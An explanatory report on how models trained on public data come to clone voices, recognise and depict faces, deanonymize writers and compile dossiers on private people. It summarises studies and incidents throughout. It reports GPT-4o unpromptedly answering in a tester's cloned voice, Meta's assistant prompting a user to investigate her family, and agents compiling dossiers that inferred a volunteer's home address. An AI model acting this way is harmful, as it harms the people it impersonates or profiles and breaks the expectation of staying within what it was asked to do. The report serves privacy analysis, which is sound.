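# When models trained on public data acquire capabilities aimed at individual people

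## What does it mean for a model to have a capability aimed at individual people?

A person-targeted capability is an AI system's ability to produce output that concerns one identifiable real person. Examples include cloning a particular woman's voice and compiling a file on a private individual's family, habits and address. These capabilities often appear in systems that developers trained on public data with no particular person in mind. Public data is material anyone can access without breaking in, whether or not the people in it agreed to its reuse. Most pieces of this material, such as a podcast, a holiday photograph or a complaint on a forum, look harmless individually. People disagree about whether the capabilities a model gains from training on them are also harmless.

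Some models can clone a person's voice. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, describe a hypothetical fraudster who clones a voice from an old YouTube video the victim had forgotten, then uses the copy to get past a bank's security checks. Image generators can depict a person's face in a scene that never happened, and recognition systems can identify whose face it is. *The Great Scrape*, a law review article, recounts how the start-up Clearview AI scraped more than three billion images to build a recognition system that police forces around the world adopted. Models can also link anonymous writing to its author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave pseudonymous profiles from the technology forum Hacker News to an AI agent, a language model that can run searches and take many steps by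 itself, and it re-identified users with few false matches. An agent can instead start with a name and compile a file on that person. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built one that writes such a file from sources anyone can query online.

Whether a capability is aimed at an individual depends on the model's output, not on anyone's intention or on whether the output causes harm. A patient who is about to lose the power of speech, for example, may well want a clone of their own voice. The output also doesn't have to be true. An invented criminal record attached to a real name concerns that person as much as an accurate one would, and *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) points out that partly correct and fabricated details do harm too.

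### From a public page to a set of weights

During training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. In a law journal article on generative AI and data privacy, Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig illustrate this with the simplest version, which predicts each word from only the one before it: "are" after "How", then "you" after "are". Modern models base their predictions on very long passages. Training improves these predictions by gradually adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights. Image and speech models are trained on different tasks, but they also end up as a large set of weights.

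Run time is the period after training, when somebody uses the finished model. The model's weights normally stay fixed during this period. Run-time information is what the user gives the model about a person, or what the model looks up about them, such as a voice clip, photographs or a page of search results.

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) contrasts language models with search engines. A search engine keeps an index that points to documents, so its operator can delete an entry. A language model spreads what it has learned across its weights, with no link back to the page it came from.

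Much of the training material comes from web scraping, the automated collection of data by programs known as bots or crawlers. Bots have crawled the web since the early 1990s, and search engines still depend on them. A site's owner can ask bots to stay away in a text file called robots.txt, but the file has no legal or technical force and works only because many bot operators choose to respect it. *The Great Scrape* stresses that bots gather and keep information at a scale that copying pages by hand could never approach.

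The resulting collections are enormous and include material from and about many people. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was trained on 2.3 billion scraped images, and Duffourc and colleagues note that hundreds of thousands of them came from individuals on sites such as Pinterest, Tumblr, Flickr and WordPress. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, a large open training set of text, and estimate that it contains about 12.6 million email addresses and 280,000 North American phone numbers.

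Hardly anyone posted this material with model training in mind, and much of it was posted by others, such as schools, employers, journalists and relatives. For example, researchers at the University of Washington built the MegaFace dataset, a collection of over four million face images for training recognition systems, partly from decades-old photographs on Flickr. King and Saade relate that in 2019 New York Times reporters traced pictures of young children in the set back to the people who had posted them, many of them the parents. None had known the pictures were in the dataset, and some of the children, by then teenagers or older, resented it.

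### Three routes from a person to an output

Suppose a system produces a particular woman's birthday, voice or street. The information about her can reach the system by any of three routes.

Information about a person may already be in a model's weights. That person is a memorised target if their own data left enough trace there for the model to reproduce or recognise them. For example, a chatbot with no internet access can correctly give a famous actor's birthplace. Models reproduce facts about well-known people much more reliably than facts about others. Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people from Wikidata, the open database behind Wikipedia, checking whether the models ranked true facts about them above 100 false alternatives. Half of the people had a large web presence and half had a small one. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B ranked the true answer first 38.8% of the time for the well-known people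 and 22.4% for the others. Even the lesser-known half had Wikidata entries, which most people do not, so the figure for private citizens is presumably lower still.

Researchers disagree about how much this memory route matters. Subramani and colleagues fed an open model, Pythia-6.9b, the words that came just before each of 483 personal details in its training text. It completed 13.6% of the details exactly, including nearly a fifth of the email addresses. They call such memorization rampant. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, think the field has overstated the problem. They argue that text that occurred fewer than four times in the initial training data poses no significant risk, although later fine-tuning on smaller datasets does. The Pythia experiment is compatible with their view, because someone who already has the exact words before an email address probably has the page with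 the address on it. But *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports that a newer model, Llama 3.2, leaked personal data in response to plain questions about people's birthdays, email addresses and homes. The risk from memorization is therefore real but narrow, mostly affecting people whose details recur in the training data.

The model may instead get its information about the woman from a sample it is given. Its weights then contribute only a general skill, learned from many people's data, that works on people who were not in that data. A suitable speech model, for example, can read out any sentence in her voice if given a few seconds of her voicemail greeting. It has learned from thousands of other speakers how voices differ, and the greeting determines which voice it produces. Photographs can serve as samples too. Mireshghallah and Li recall that in April 2025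 people started uploading pictures of dim bars and random street corners to ChatGPT, which often worked out where they had been taken. It could do this without any training data about the photographer.

A model may also search for information about a person and apply a general skill to what it finds. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) describes a woman who shared a video of herself singing with her daughter. Meta's assistant then started prompting her to investigate information about her family, though she had not been looking for a surveillance tool. In April 2025, users of the Chinese platform Weibo discovered that an AI search feature, given someone's user ID, could summarise that person's posts and reveal personal details they did not want exposed.

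Recalling a fact about a person and inferring it are harder to tell apart in a given output than in theory. Staufer and Morehouse asked GPT-4o to state 50 features of everyday European residents, starting from little more than a name, and it got 11 of them right at least 60% of the time, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. They caution that the model may have inferred these features rather than remembered them, since a name reveals a good deal about a person's sex, origin and native language. They observe that the model also did well on blue eyes, which are rare worldwide. This is weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because blue eyes are less rare among Europeans, and a model could make a decent guess at the eye colour of a Danish woman called Ingrid without ever having come across her.

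A model can also combine search with inference. One of the dossiers by Paleka and colleagues gave a volunteer's home address, which he did not believe was recorded anywhere on the internet. The agent had found the name of his family's email domain by searching, then used its general ability to draw inferences to work out the address from that name.

Mireshghallah and Li make much the same distinctions when they describe a model as acting as a data store, an inference engine or a search engine. They found that, of 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data, 5.8% with inferring facts about people, and 0.2% with gathering scattered facts. (A language model classified the papers, with 96% accuracy on a sample that people checked.) The two 2026 studies by Lermen, Paleka and their colleagues have begun to correct this imbalance.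 The distinction matters because the way a model comes to target someone limits what a remedy can do. Deleting a woman's records before training can keep a model from memorising them, but it does not stop someone who has her voicemail greeting from using it.

### Harmless to whom, and for which use?

A piece of data is individually harmless if someone who had only that piece could not readily use it to hurt the person it concerns. Some of what scrapers collect fails this test. King and Saade mention US Social Security numbers in training data, and one archive of Common Crawl, a scrape of the web that many developers use, contained roughly 12,000 working passwords and access keys.

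In the harder cases, whether information is harmless depends on who bears the risk, how the information is used, and when. A parent who uploads a child's photograph judges it harmless, perhaps rightly from the parent's own position, but the child in MegaFace had no say. In an example that Mireshghallah and Li reproduce, ChatGPT's research feature found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. Even a cat's name can be risky to reveal, because websites ask for it when a user has forgotten a password. A recorded voice carries a similar risk once banks start to accept voices as proof of identity. Harmless information can also become harmful as technology changes. Nobody uploading a snapshot in 2005 could have known what face recognition would later be able to do with it.

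Companies that scrape tend to skip these questions and rely on the word "public". Clearview has defended itself by saying that it searches only publicly available data, and hiQ Labs, which scraped LinkedIn profiles, argued that users had no privacy interest left in what they had made public. *The Great Scrape* calls this idea incoherent. Shoppers in a pharmacy can glimpse what another customer takes off the shelf, but that doesn't entitle the whole world to record and use it. "Public" can mean widely known, officially designated as open, or simply "not private", and in the last sense it assumes what the scraper needs to prove. The objection is close to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, the view that privacy is violated when information flows against the norms of the setting it came from. The article stops well short of calling for a ban, since without scraping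 there would be no usable web search, and much research and journalism would suffer.

Two older ideas address what can go wrong when someone combines harmless pieces of information. The mosaic theory is the claim that pieces of information that are each harmless or lawful to gather can together be harmful or call for legal protection. Practical obscurity is the protection people get because public facts about them are scattered and hard to gather. American courts drew on both ideas, mostly in disputes over government records and police tracking, long before anyone could automate the gathering.

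AI agents weaken the protection of obscurity because they make it easy to gather scattered information about a person. Lermen and colleagues conclude that obscurity no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms. There is also some evidence for the mosaic claim. Of 89 volunteers who read the dossiers that Paleka and colleagues' agent had written about them, 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. People with the most to hide are unlikely to volunteer for such a study.

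It is unclear whether the mosaic claim is a good guide to governing AI training and capabilities. In the usual mosaic, as in a dossier, every piece of information is about the same person. The recordings used to train a voice model are mostly of other people, and they don't form a picture of the woman with the voicemail greeting until somebody supplies the clip. It is also unclear whether person-targeted capabilities need separate rules, or whether the laws on fraud, harassment and data protection, which apply whatever tool the offender uses, are enough.

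## How can a model copy a voice it was never trained on?

Voice cloning is now the clearest example of a general skill, but until a few years ago a model had to be trained on a voice to copy it. Ali, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures*, tried older and newer methods while building a collection of real and fake recordings of ten public figures, including Barack Obama and Elon Musk. Training a model for a single speaker took at least 24 hours of that person's speech and about five days on three high-end graphics processors. Adapting a model that had already learned from many speakers took one to three hours of speech. The newest models needed only one clip and its transcript, and performed better than the models trained for a single speaker.

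Zero-shot voice cloning means copying a voice from a short clip without any further training. Obama's voice is a poor test of it because recordings of him are widely available online, and the newest models may well have trained on some. A proper test needs speakers who are known to be absent from the training data.

### Continuing a three-second clip

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, which treats speech much as a language model treats text. A language model works with discrete pieces, so the first step is to turn sound into codes. An existing audio-compression program, EnCodec, cuts a recording into 75 slices per second and describes each slice with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. Ten seconds of speech becomes a table of 750 rows and eight columns. The first code in each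 row carries the most information, including much of what identifies the speaker, and each later code fills in some of what the earlier ones left out.

VALL-E then learns to predict these codes. It was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, with transcripts from a speech-recognition program. One network predicts the first code of each slice from the codes before it and the phonemes, the basic sounds of the words. A second network predicts the other seven codes, using a three-second sample from the same recording as a guide.

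To clone a voice, a user supplies a three-second clip, its transcript and a new sentence. The model receives the phonemes of the transcript and the sentence, followed by the codes of the clip, and predicts the codes that come next. In the audiobooks it was trained on, the speaker seldom changes partway through a recording, so the most likely continuation is in the same voice. EnCodec turns the predicted codes back into sound.

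VALL-E copies more than the speaker's voice. Wang and colleagues found that it produced speech with an echo when given a clip with an echo, and angry speech when given an angry clip, although nobody had labelled the training recordings for echo or emotion. The model had learned to keep the sound consistent, and that includes the speaker's identity.

### Filling in a hidden stretch

Meta's Voicebox gained the same ability through a different kind of training. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) hid a stretch covering at least 70% of each training recording and trained a network to restore it from the remaining sound and the full transcript. The English version was trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. Voicebox used no labels for speaker or mood, which earlier systems mostly relied on.

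Voicebox works on a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that records how much energy a sound has at each pitch in each hundredth of a second. It starts with random noise and moves it towards speech in small steps, and the network supplies the direction of each step. During training the right direction is easy to compute, because the real recording is at hand: it is the straight line from the noise to that recording. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's direction and the right one, counting only the hidden part:

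$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, m\odot\big[(x-x_0)-v_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,x_{\text{ctx}},\,z)\big]\big\rVert^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x$$

Here *x* is the real spectrogram, *x*₀ is the noise, and *x*ₜ is a mixture of the two, running from pure noise at *t* = 0 to pure speech at *t* = 1. The mask *m* equals 1 where the recording is hidden and 0 elsewhere. The network *v*, with weights θ, receives the mixture, *t*, the visible part of the recording (*x*_ctx) and the phoneme due at each moment (*z*). The symbol 𝔼 means an average over many recordings, masks and noise samples. The published formula also contains a tiny constant that makes almost no difference.

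The formula doesn't include the speaker's identity, but the network can reduce its error by working out what the voice is like from the visible part, and it gets good at this over thousands of hours. Cloning needs no extra mechanism because the user's clip serves as the visible part and the new sentence is a hidden stretch for the model to fill in. A multilingual version that had never trained on a recording of one person speaking two languages could take a clip in one language and produce speech in another, though the match was weaker.

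### Measuring how alike two voices are

Researchers usually judge clones by speaker similarity, a score from a separate model built to recognise speakers. That model turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that recordings of one person get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists. It runs from −1 to 1, and some papers multiply it by 100.

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the score on recordings of real people. They used 100 pairs of recordings of the same speaker and 100 pairs of different speakers, all from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings. The same-speaker pairs averaged 0.66, with the middle half between 0.57 and 0.76. The different-speaker pairs averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17. The two groups are far apart, but there is no fixed score at which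 two recordings count as the same person.

On a LibriSpeech test with three-second clips, an earlier system called YourTTS scored 0.337, VALL-E 0.580 and Voicebox 0.681. Real recordings of the same speakers scored 0.754. YourTTS therefore produced voices that were closer to the target than a stranger's would be, but not close enough to pass for the same person. Voicebox was well inside the range that Kim and colleagues found for real pairs. (The VALL-E and Voicebox figures compare each clone with a version of the clip that had been through the system's own audio processing, which is slightly generous. Against the original clip, Voicebox scored 0.662.)

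The right baseline for a clone's score is the score that real recordings get on the same test, because that score changes with the recordings chosen, the length of the clips and the recognition model used.

### How much the training data matters

None of the LibriSpeech speakers were in VALL-E's training data. Wang and colleagues also compared VALL-E with YourTTS on 108 speakers from VCTK, a collection of recordings by people with many different accents. This comparison was more telling because YourTTS had trained on 97 of those speakers and VALL-E on none.

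| Speakers tested | Source of the speech | 3-second clip | 5-second clip | 10-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 108 | YourTTS | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.394 |
| All 108 | VALL-E | 0.382 | 0.423 | 0.484 |
| All 108 | Real recordings | 0.546 | 0.591 | 0.620 |
| The 11 new to both systems | YourTTS | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.344 |
| The 11 new to both systems | VALL-E | 0.389 | 0.380 | 0.414 |
| The 11 new to both systems | Real recordings | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.586 |

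VALL-E scored higher than YourTTS at every clip length. The YourTTS scores also suggest that training on a speaker's voice helped very little. With three-second clips, YourTTS scored 0.357 on the whole group and 0.331 on the 11 people who were not in its training data. Real recordings of those 11 also scored a little below average, so the difference may not all be due to training.

VALL-E had a different design from YourTTS and far more training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the design or the data made the difference. When people rated similarity on a five-point scale, with three-second clips from 60 of the VCTK speakers, VALL-E scored 3.81 and YourTTS 3.70, both well below the 4.29 for real recordings. On LibriSpeech, VALL-E scored 4.38 and real recordings 4.5. Wang and colleagues attributed the weaker VCTK result to accents, which were scarce in the training audiobooks. So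 a model can copy the voice of a person who isn't in its training data, but it seems to help if the data includes people who sound somewhat like them.

In another of their experiments, withholding the clip from VALL-E's first network reduced similarity from 0.585 to 0.236, while the rate of wrong words stayed at 5.9%. The weights were therefore enough to produce intelligible speech, but the speaker's identity came mostly from the three-second clip supplied at run time. Consistent with this, when Kim and colleagues retrained Voicebox without ten of its speakers, it could still copy their voices.

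A model can learn to copy unfamiliar voices from recordings of a few hundred other people. In *U-Style*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a Mandarin cloning model on about 100 hours of speech from 227 speakers, and again on 500 hours from 478 speakers. Thirty listeners rated how similar the clones sounded to people who were in neither set. Across three groups of these people, the average ratings were 4.16 to 4.20 out of 5 with the smaller set and 4.20 to 4.26 with the larger one, a gain within the margin of error. Their rebuilt version of VALL-E, trained on 5,000 hours, scored only slightly higher, at 4.23 to 4.29. A rival design that compressed each voice into a single embedding scored no more than 3.81 when trained on the same 500 hours.

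Within that range, the design of the model mattered more than the amount of data. It is hard to say more, because the hours of data and the number of speakers increased together, and a five-point scale leaves little room for improvement above 4.2. Ratings of naturalness did not clearly improve with more data.

### Cloning in late 2026

Developers have kept adding data anyway. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the San Francisco company Zyphra that was trained on 6.1 million hours of speech from public and private collections, about a hundred times as much as VALL-E. The model is small enough to generate speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air, and anyone can download its weights and code.

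ZONOS3-Mini, an open model from Zyphra, can copy a voice directly from the audio of a clip or from an embedding that reduces the voice to 192 numbers. The embedding now gives the closer match, although that approach had looked inferior in 2023. It scored 81.2 out of 100, against 69.8 for direct audio, averaged over 55 sets of recordings in up to 35 languages. In a four-language comparison on clean recordings, the model scored 83.1 for similarity, close to the commercial services ElevenLabs v4 (82.9) and Cartesia Sonic 3.6 (85.0), although both services got more words right on everyday recordings.

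VALL-E and Voicebox acquired the ability to clone voices through general training in prediction. By 2026, developers were training models explicitly for cloning. In the last stage of ZONOS3-Mini's training, Clark and colleagues had the model produce eight attempts at a sentence and rewarded those with fewer wrong words and a higher similarity score.

Some of the new similarity scores look too good, because the clones scored higher than real speech by the same person. On clean recordings, real speech scored 70.7, ZONOS3-Mini 83.4 and another open model, OmniVoice, 87.6. Part of the explanation for ZONOS3-Mini may be that the recognition model used to grade it in the test was also used to reward it in training. A more general reason is that people sound different from one recording to the next, whereas a clone stays close to its clip. Clark and colleagues found that clones from an early version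 scored 58 against the clip and 52 against another recording of the same speaker. Human listeners showed the same effect. The 25 listeners in the study by Kim and colleagues gave Voicebox's clones 4.47 out of 5 for similarity and real recordings only 3.70. On everyday recordings, which are noisier and more varied, real speech still scored slightly higher than ZONOS3-Mini, at 79.3 to 77.3.

ZONOS3-Mini is one of many models that can copy a voice they were never trained on. On the English part of a widely used test called Seed-TTS-Eval, *FireRedTTS3* (2026) lists similarity scores from 67.0 to 73.5 for four other systems and reports a higher score for its own. VALL-E's method of continuing a clip is still in use. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that can take the clip as a separate reference, continue from it, or do both. On each part of the same test, doing both raised similarity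 by 4 to 8 points compared with using the reference alone.

A model can usually copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), similarity to the original voice rose with clip length up to about four seconds and then levelled off, and clips under two seconds did much worse. Listeners in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) rated similarity at 3.87 out of 5 for two-second clips and 4.03 for eight-second ones. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish system, found more benefit from longer clips. Its similarity score was 0.56 at five seconds and between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds, in a test with only four speakers. With clips longer than half a minute, the system produced garbled speech, and with loud enough background noise it skipped between 29% and 49% of the words. A typical voicemail greeting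 is therefore long enough for any of these systems, but one recorded on a busy street might not work.

### GPT-4o and the tester's voice

A model can also imitate someone without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a model that can hold spoken conversations, describes rare cases during testing in which the model answered in a voice like the user's. In the recording OpenAI published, the model breaks off, shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the outside tester's.

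OpenAI does not explain how this happened, but one would expect it from the way VALL-E works. GPT-4o uses a single network for incoming and outgoing sound, so the user's speech is part of what the model continues from. If the model loses track of whose turn it is, the natural continuation is more speech from the user. OpenAI already knew that voice cloning was possible, since it had a cloning system called Voice Engine and had listed impersonation among the risks. The surprise was that cloning could happen in an ordinary conversation, with the user's own speech serving as the clip.

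OpenAI left the ability in the model and restricted the model's output. It trained GPT-4o further on examples in which the right answer was always in one of a few preset voices, recorded with actors. It also added a separate program that checks the audio as the model speaks and stops it if the voice is not the chosen one. In OpenAI's own tests, this program caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. For English conversations its precision was 0.96, so about one alarm in 25 was false. These results apply only to a product that OpenAI runs on its own servers.

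### Whether listeners can tell

A high similarity score means that a recognition model classifies two voices as the same person's. Human listeners may judge differently, and researchers have asked them separately whether a clone sounds like the same person and whether it sounds like a real person.

Listeners usually judge a voice clone to be the same person as the speaker it copies. Barrington and colleagues (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played listeners pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener said yes to 100% of pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83.3% of pairs of a real clip and a clone, and 11.1% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. The low last figure shows that listeners weren't simply saying yes to everything.

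The listeners in that study were also poor at telling whether a voice was AI-generated. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that they were right only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many other studies put accuracy between 60% and 80%, and one, with university students, put it at 42%. Practice and being a native speaker of the language improve accuracy, but a background in computing does not. Many of these studies used older cloning systems, so their figures probably overstate how accurate listeners are today.

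Most of the experiments don't account for whether the listener knows the speaker, which matters in real life. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) used only unfamiliar voices and notes that a partner or close friend, who remembers in detail how someone talks, may be harder to fool. Listeners don't seem to get the same protection when the speaker is merely famous. Ali and colleagues asked 32 people to sort real clips from fake ones, and they judged 61.9% of the fake clips of politicians and other public figures to be real. Each person heard only one of these fakes, so the exact percentage means little, but many people can clearly be fooled by an imitation of a voice they have often heard on television.

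*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), the study closest to a fraud victim's situation, tested people on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some recorded by humans and some AI-generated. On average, they did worse than chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion as signs of a real person, all of which current systems can imitate. They also mistook many of the human recordings for AI. The participants knew that some of the voices were artificial, while someone who answers a call from what sounds like a frightened relative has no such warning, though they have the advantage of knowing the relative.

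Such experiments show that voice fraud is feasible, but they don't measure how common it is or how much it costs. The actual deceptions that Ali and colleagues recount are political. In 2024 someone used a fake recording of President Biden to try to influence who voted in the New Hampshire primary, and another fake imitated London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, talking about Armistice Day. The risk to ordinary people depends heavily on who controls the cloning system. A company that clones voices on its own servers can require proof that the speaker has agreed, and can block customers who cheat. But someone who downloads an open model can run it on their own computer and remove any consent check built into the software.

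## How do models learn to recognise and depict a particular person's face?

Face recognition is older than voice cloning and works much like speaker recognition, except that the embeddings come from photographs. Pictures of the same person get similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Image generators later used these embeddings to depict people.

### Turning a face into numbers

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, three Google researchers, described an influential version in *FaceNet* (2015). Their network learned from photographs in groups of three: a picture *a*, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. Training reduced this quantity:

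$$\mathcal{L}=\sum \max\big(0,\;\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2+\alpha\big)$$

Here *f* gives the 128 numbers for a photograph, and α is a fixed margin. A group adds nothing to the total once the stranger's picture is at least α further from *a* than the matching picture is. The formula contains no names or fixed list of people. To satisfy it for millions of groups, the network has to find features of a face that stay the same when the light, the angle or the haircut changes.

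The features a network learns for telling faces apart also work on people it has never seen. FaceNet learned from up to 200 million photographs of about eight million people, and its developers held out a million pictures of other people for testing. It correctly classified 99.63% of pairs in a public test, Labeled Faces in the Wild, as showing the same person or two different people. It can recognise a new person from one reference photograph, without further training.

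Google did not share its photographs, but in 2016 Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about ten million pictures of roughly 100,000 people, gathered from the web. Microsoft described these people as celebrities, though they included journalists, writers and activists, some of them critics of surveillance. The company withdrew the set in 2019 after press coverage, but other laboratories already had copies and continued to train recognisers on cleaned-up versions. A recogniser trained on these faces works on almost anyone's, so the set also affected people who were not in it.

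Clearview AI uses the more than three billion pictures it scraped mainly as a gallery to search. When a police officer submits a photograph, the network converts the face into a list of numbers, and the software finds the most similar lists in the gallery and returns the web pages their pictures came from. Because the network has learned a general skill that works on new faces, Clearview can find a woman from a picture somebody once posted of her, even if no picture of her was used in training.

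Searching a gallery that large also produces false matches. If two strangers' faces matched once in every million comparisons, a search of three billion pictures would return about 3,000 pictures of the wrong person. A match is a lead for an investigator to check, and it becomes less reliable as the gallery grows.

### Faces a generator already knows

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns to remove random noise that has been added to photographs, using each photograph's caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it using a description as the guide.

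If thousands of training pictures of an actor are captioned with the actor's name, the model learns to produce that face from the name alone. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), Verma, Rassin and colleagues estimated how many pictures this takes by comparing the number of training pictures of various people and artistic styles with how well Stable Diffusion models imitated each one. Imitation became reliable at between 200 and 700 pictures, depending on the model and the kind of subject. Few private citizens have that many captioned photographs of themselves on the open web.

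Image generators reproduce a particular photograph much less often than they reproduce a face. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated 500 images from each of the 350,000 captions whose pictures recurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data. They found 109 near-copies of training pictures, more than half of them photographs of a recognisable person. Since they searched where copying was most likely, the rate for ordinary pictures must be far lower. A generator that has learned an actor's face can still depict the actor in scenes that were never photographed.

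### Adapting a generator to anyone

An image generator that wasn't trained on pictures of a particular person can learn their face later through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on photographs of them. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that three to five pictures of a subject could be enough. The method ties the subject to a rarely used word, which then works in prompts the way a celebrity's name does. So few pictures are enough because the model has already learned from millions of other people how a face looks in profile, in shadow or laughing, and has to learn only what is different about this one.

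Most people who fine-tune image models now use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

*W* is one of the model's large tables of weights, and *B* and *A* are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If *B* is eight columns wide and *A* is eight rows deep, *B* and *A* together hold only 16,000. Because they are so small, training them takes few computing resources and the result is easy to share. The person's likeness is stored in a small file, which anyone with the same base model can download and use to produce new pictures of that person.

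Another approach requires no training on the person being depicted. Developers train a generator on photographs of many people, giving it each photograph's caption and a set of numbers that a face recogniser computes from the person's face. The generator learns to produce the face that matches the numbers. A user can then supply one photograph of someone new, and the recogniser, though built to identify people, computes the numbers the generator needs to depict them. Speech models copy a voice from an embedding in the same way.

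By 2026, widely used image and video products altered uploaded photographs on request, so their users did not need to know about either technique.

### How many such models people make

The best evidence on models fine-tuned to depict a particular person comes from the sites where people share them. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined Civitai, a popular site for image models, and Hugging Face, a general repository of AI models. On Civitai they found 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", a label that almost always meant realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Four-fifths of these models were LoRA files. Users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open model. Users uploaded almost 2,400 more that December.

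Hawkins and colleagues checked 15,349 variants of Flux and Stable Diffusion by hand. They identified about 2,080 that depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women. They found no sign in the descriptions they examined that any of the people had consented.

Most of the popular models depict famous people. Of the 100 most downloaded, 46 depicted film and television performers, 25 musicians, 14 performers in pornography and 13 internet personalities. But more than 1,000 models carried a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Many makers reported using as few as 20 photographs, though some of the most popular models were made with about 200. Plenty of people have 20 clear photographs of themselves online, so a person no longer has to be famous for someone to make a model of their face.

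The study is less conclusive about sexual use. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and inferred intentions from tags and descriptions. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so makers had a reason not to disclose that purpose. The download figures don't show the extent of sexual use either, because a downloaded model can produce no pictures or thousands, and models shared in private groups aren't counted.

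Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) later studied demand in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. They collected 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025 on Civitai, where users can offer small payments, typically about five dollars, for a model or picture they want. Of these requests, 323 (about 7%) were for real people. Women were the subject of 289 and men of 31. Only 24 were openly sexual, but this is probably an undercount. For requests with explicit example pictures, the language model that helped with the sorting was given only the titles and descriptions, so it could have missed a real person who appeared only in the pictures.

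In four cases the requester claimed to be the subject or the subject's spouse. One did so only after other users had questioned the request. Ghosh and colleagues point out that nobody could verify such a claim and that a spouse had no way to confirm or refuse.

Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but users continued to post such requests. The site's standard notice about depicting real people appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but only 58% of the sexual ones, where it mattered more. Civitai extended the stricter policy to the whole site in May 2025, after both studies had collected their data, so neither measured whether the change worked.

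### Whether viewers can tell

Early tests used faces of people who do not exist. Nightingale and Farid (2022, PNAS) showed a mix of real and synthetic faces to 315 participants, who classified 48.2% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. A second group, who received training and feedback, reached 59%. The results show that synthetic faces look real, but viewers can compare a picture of an actual person with that person's real appearance.

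Knowing a person's face helps viewers only a little in spotting generated images of that person. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), Kramer and colleagues used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E to make pictures of film stars such as Paul Rudd and Olivia Wilde. Participants could not reliably tell these pictures from real photographs, even when they knew the actor's face well or had other photographs for comparison. This is consistent with the voice experiments with well-known politicians, and here too a parent or partner might do better.

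A viewer's best defence against being fooled by a fake picture is often what they know about the situation, for example that an actor has never met the other person in the picture. This knowledge does little to protect the person depicted from a humiliating picture, which can hurt them even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Seedance 2.0 and the voice from a photograph

In February 2026 a video model appeared to infer a man's voice from his face. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, opened Seedance 2.0, which generates picture and sound together, to testing on its Jimeng platform on 7 February. Two days later Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese film and video channel MediaStorm, posted a review. He had given the model a photograph of himself, and the resulting video had a voice very like his own. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, quotes him as saying that he had supplied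 no text or recording: "I only uploaded my face."

Pan called the results "terrifying", and his video drew millions of views. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that the model also recreated his office and a rear view of his body from the single photograph. According to another account, the rear view was of a building.

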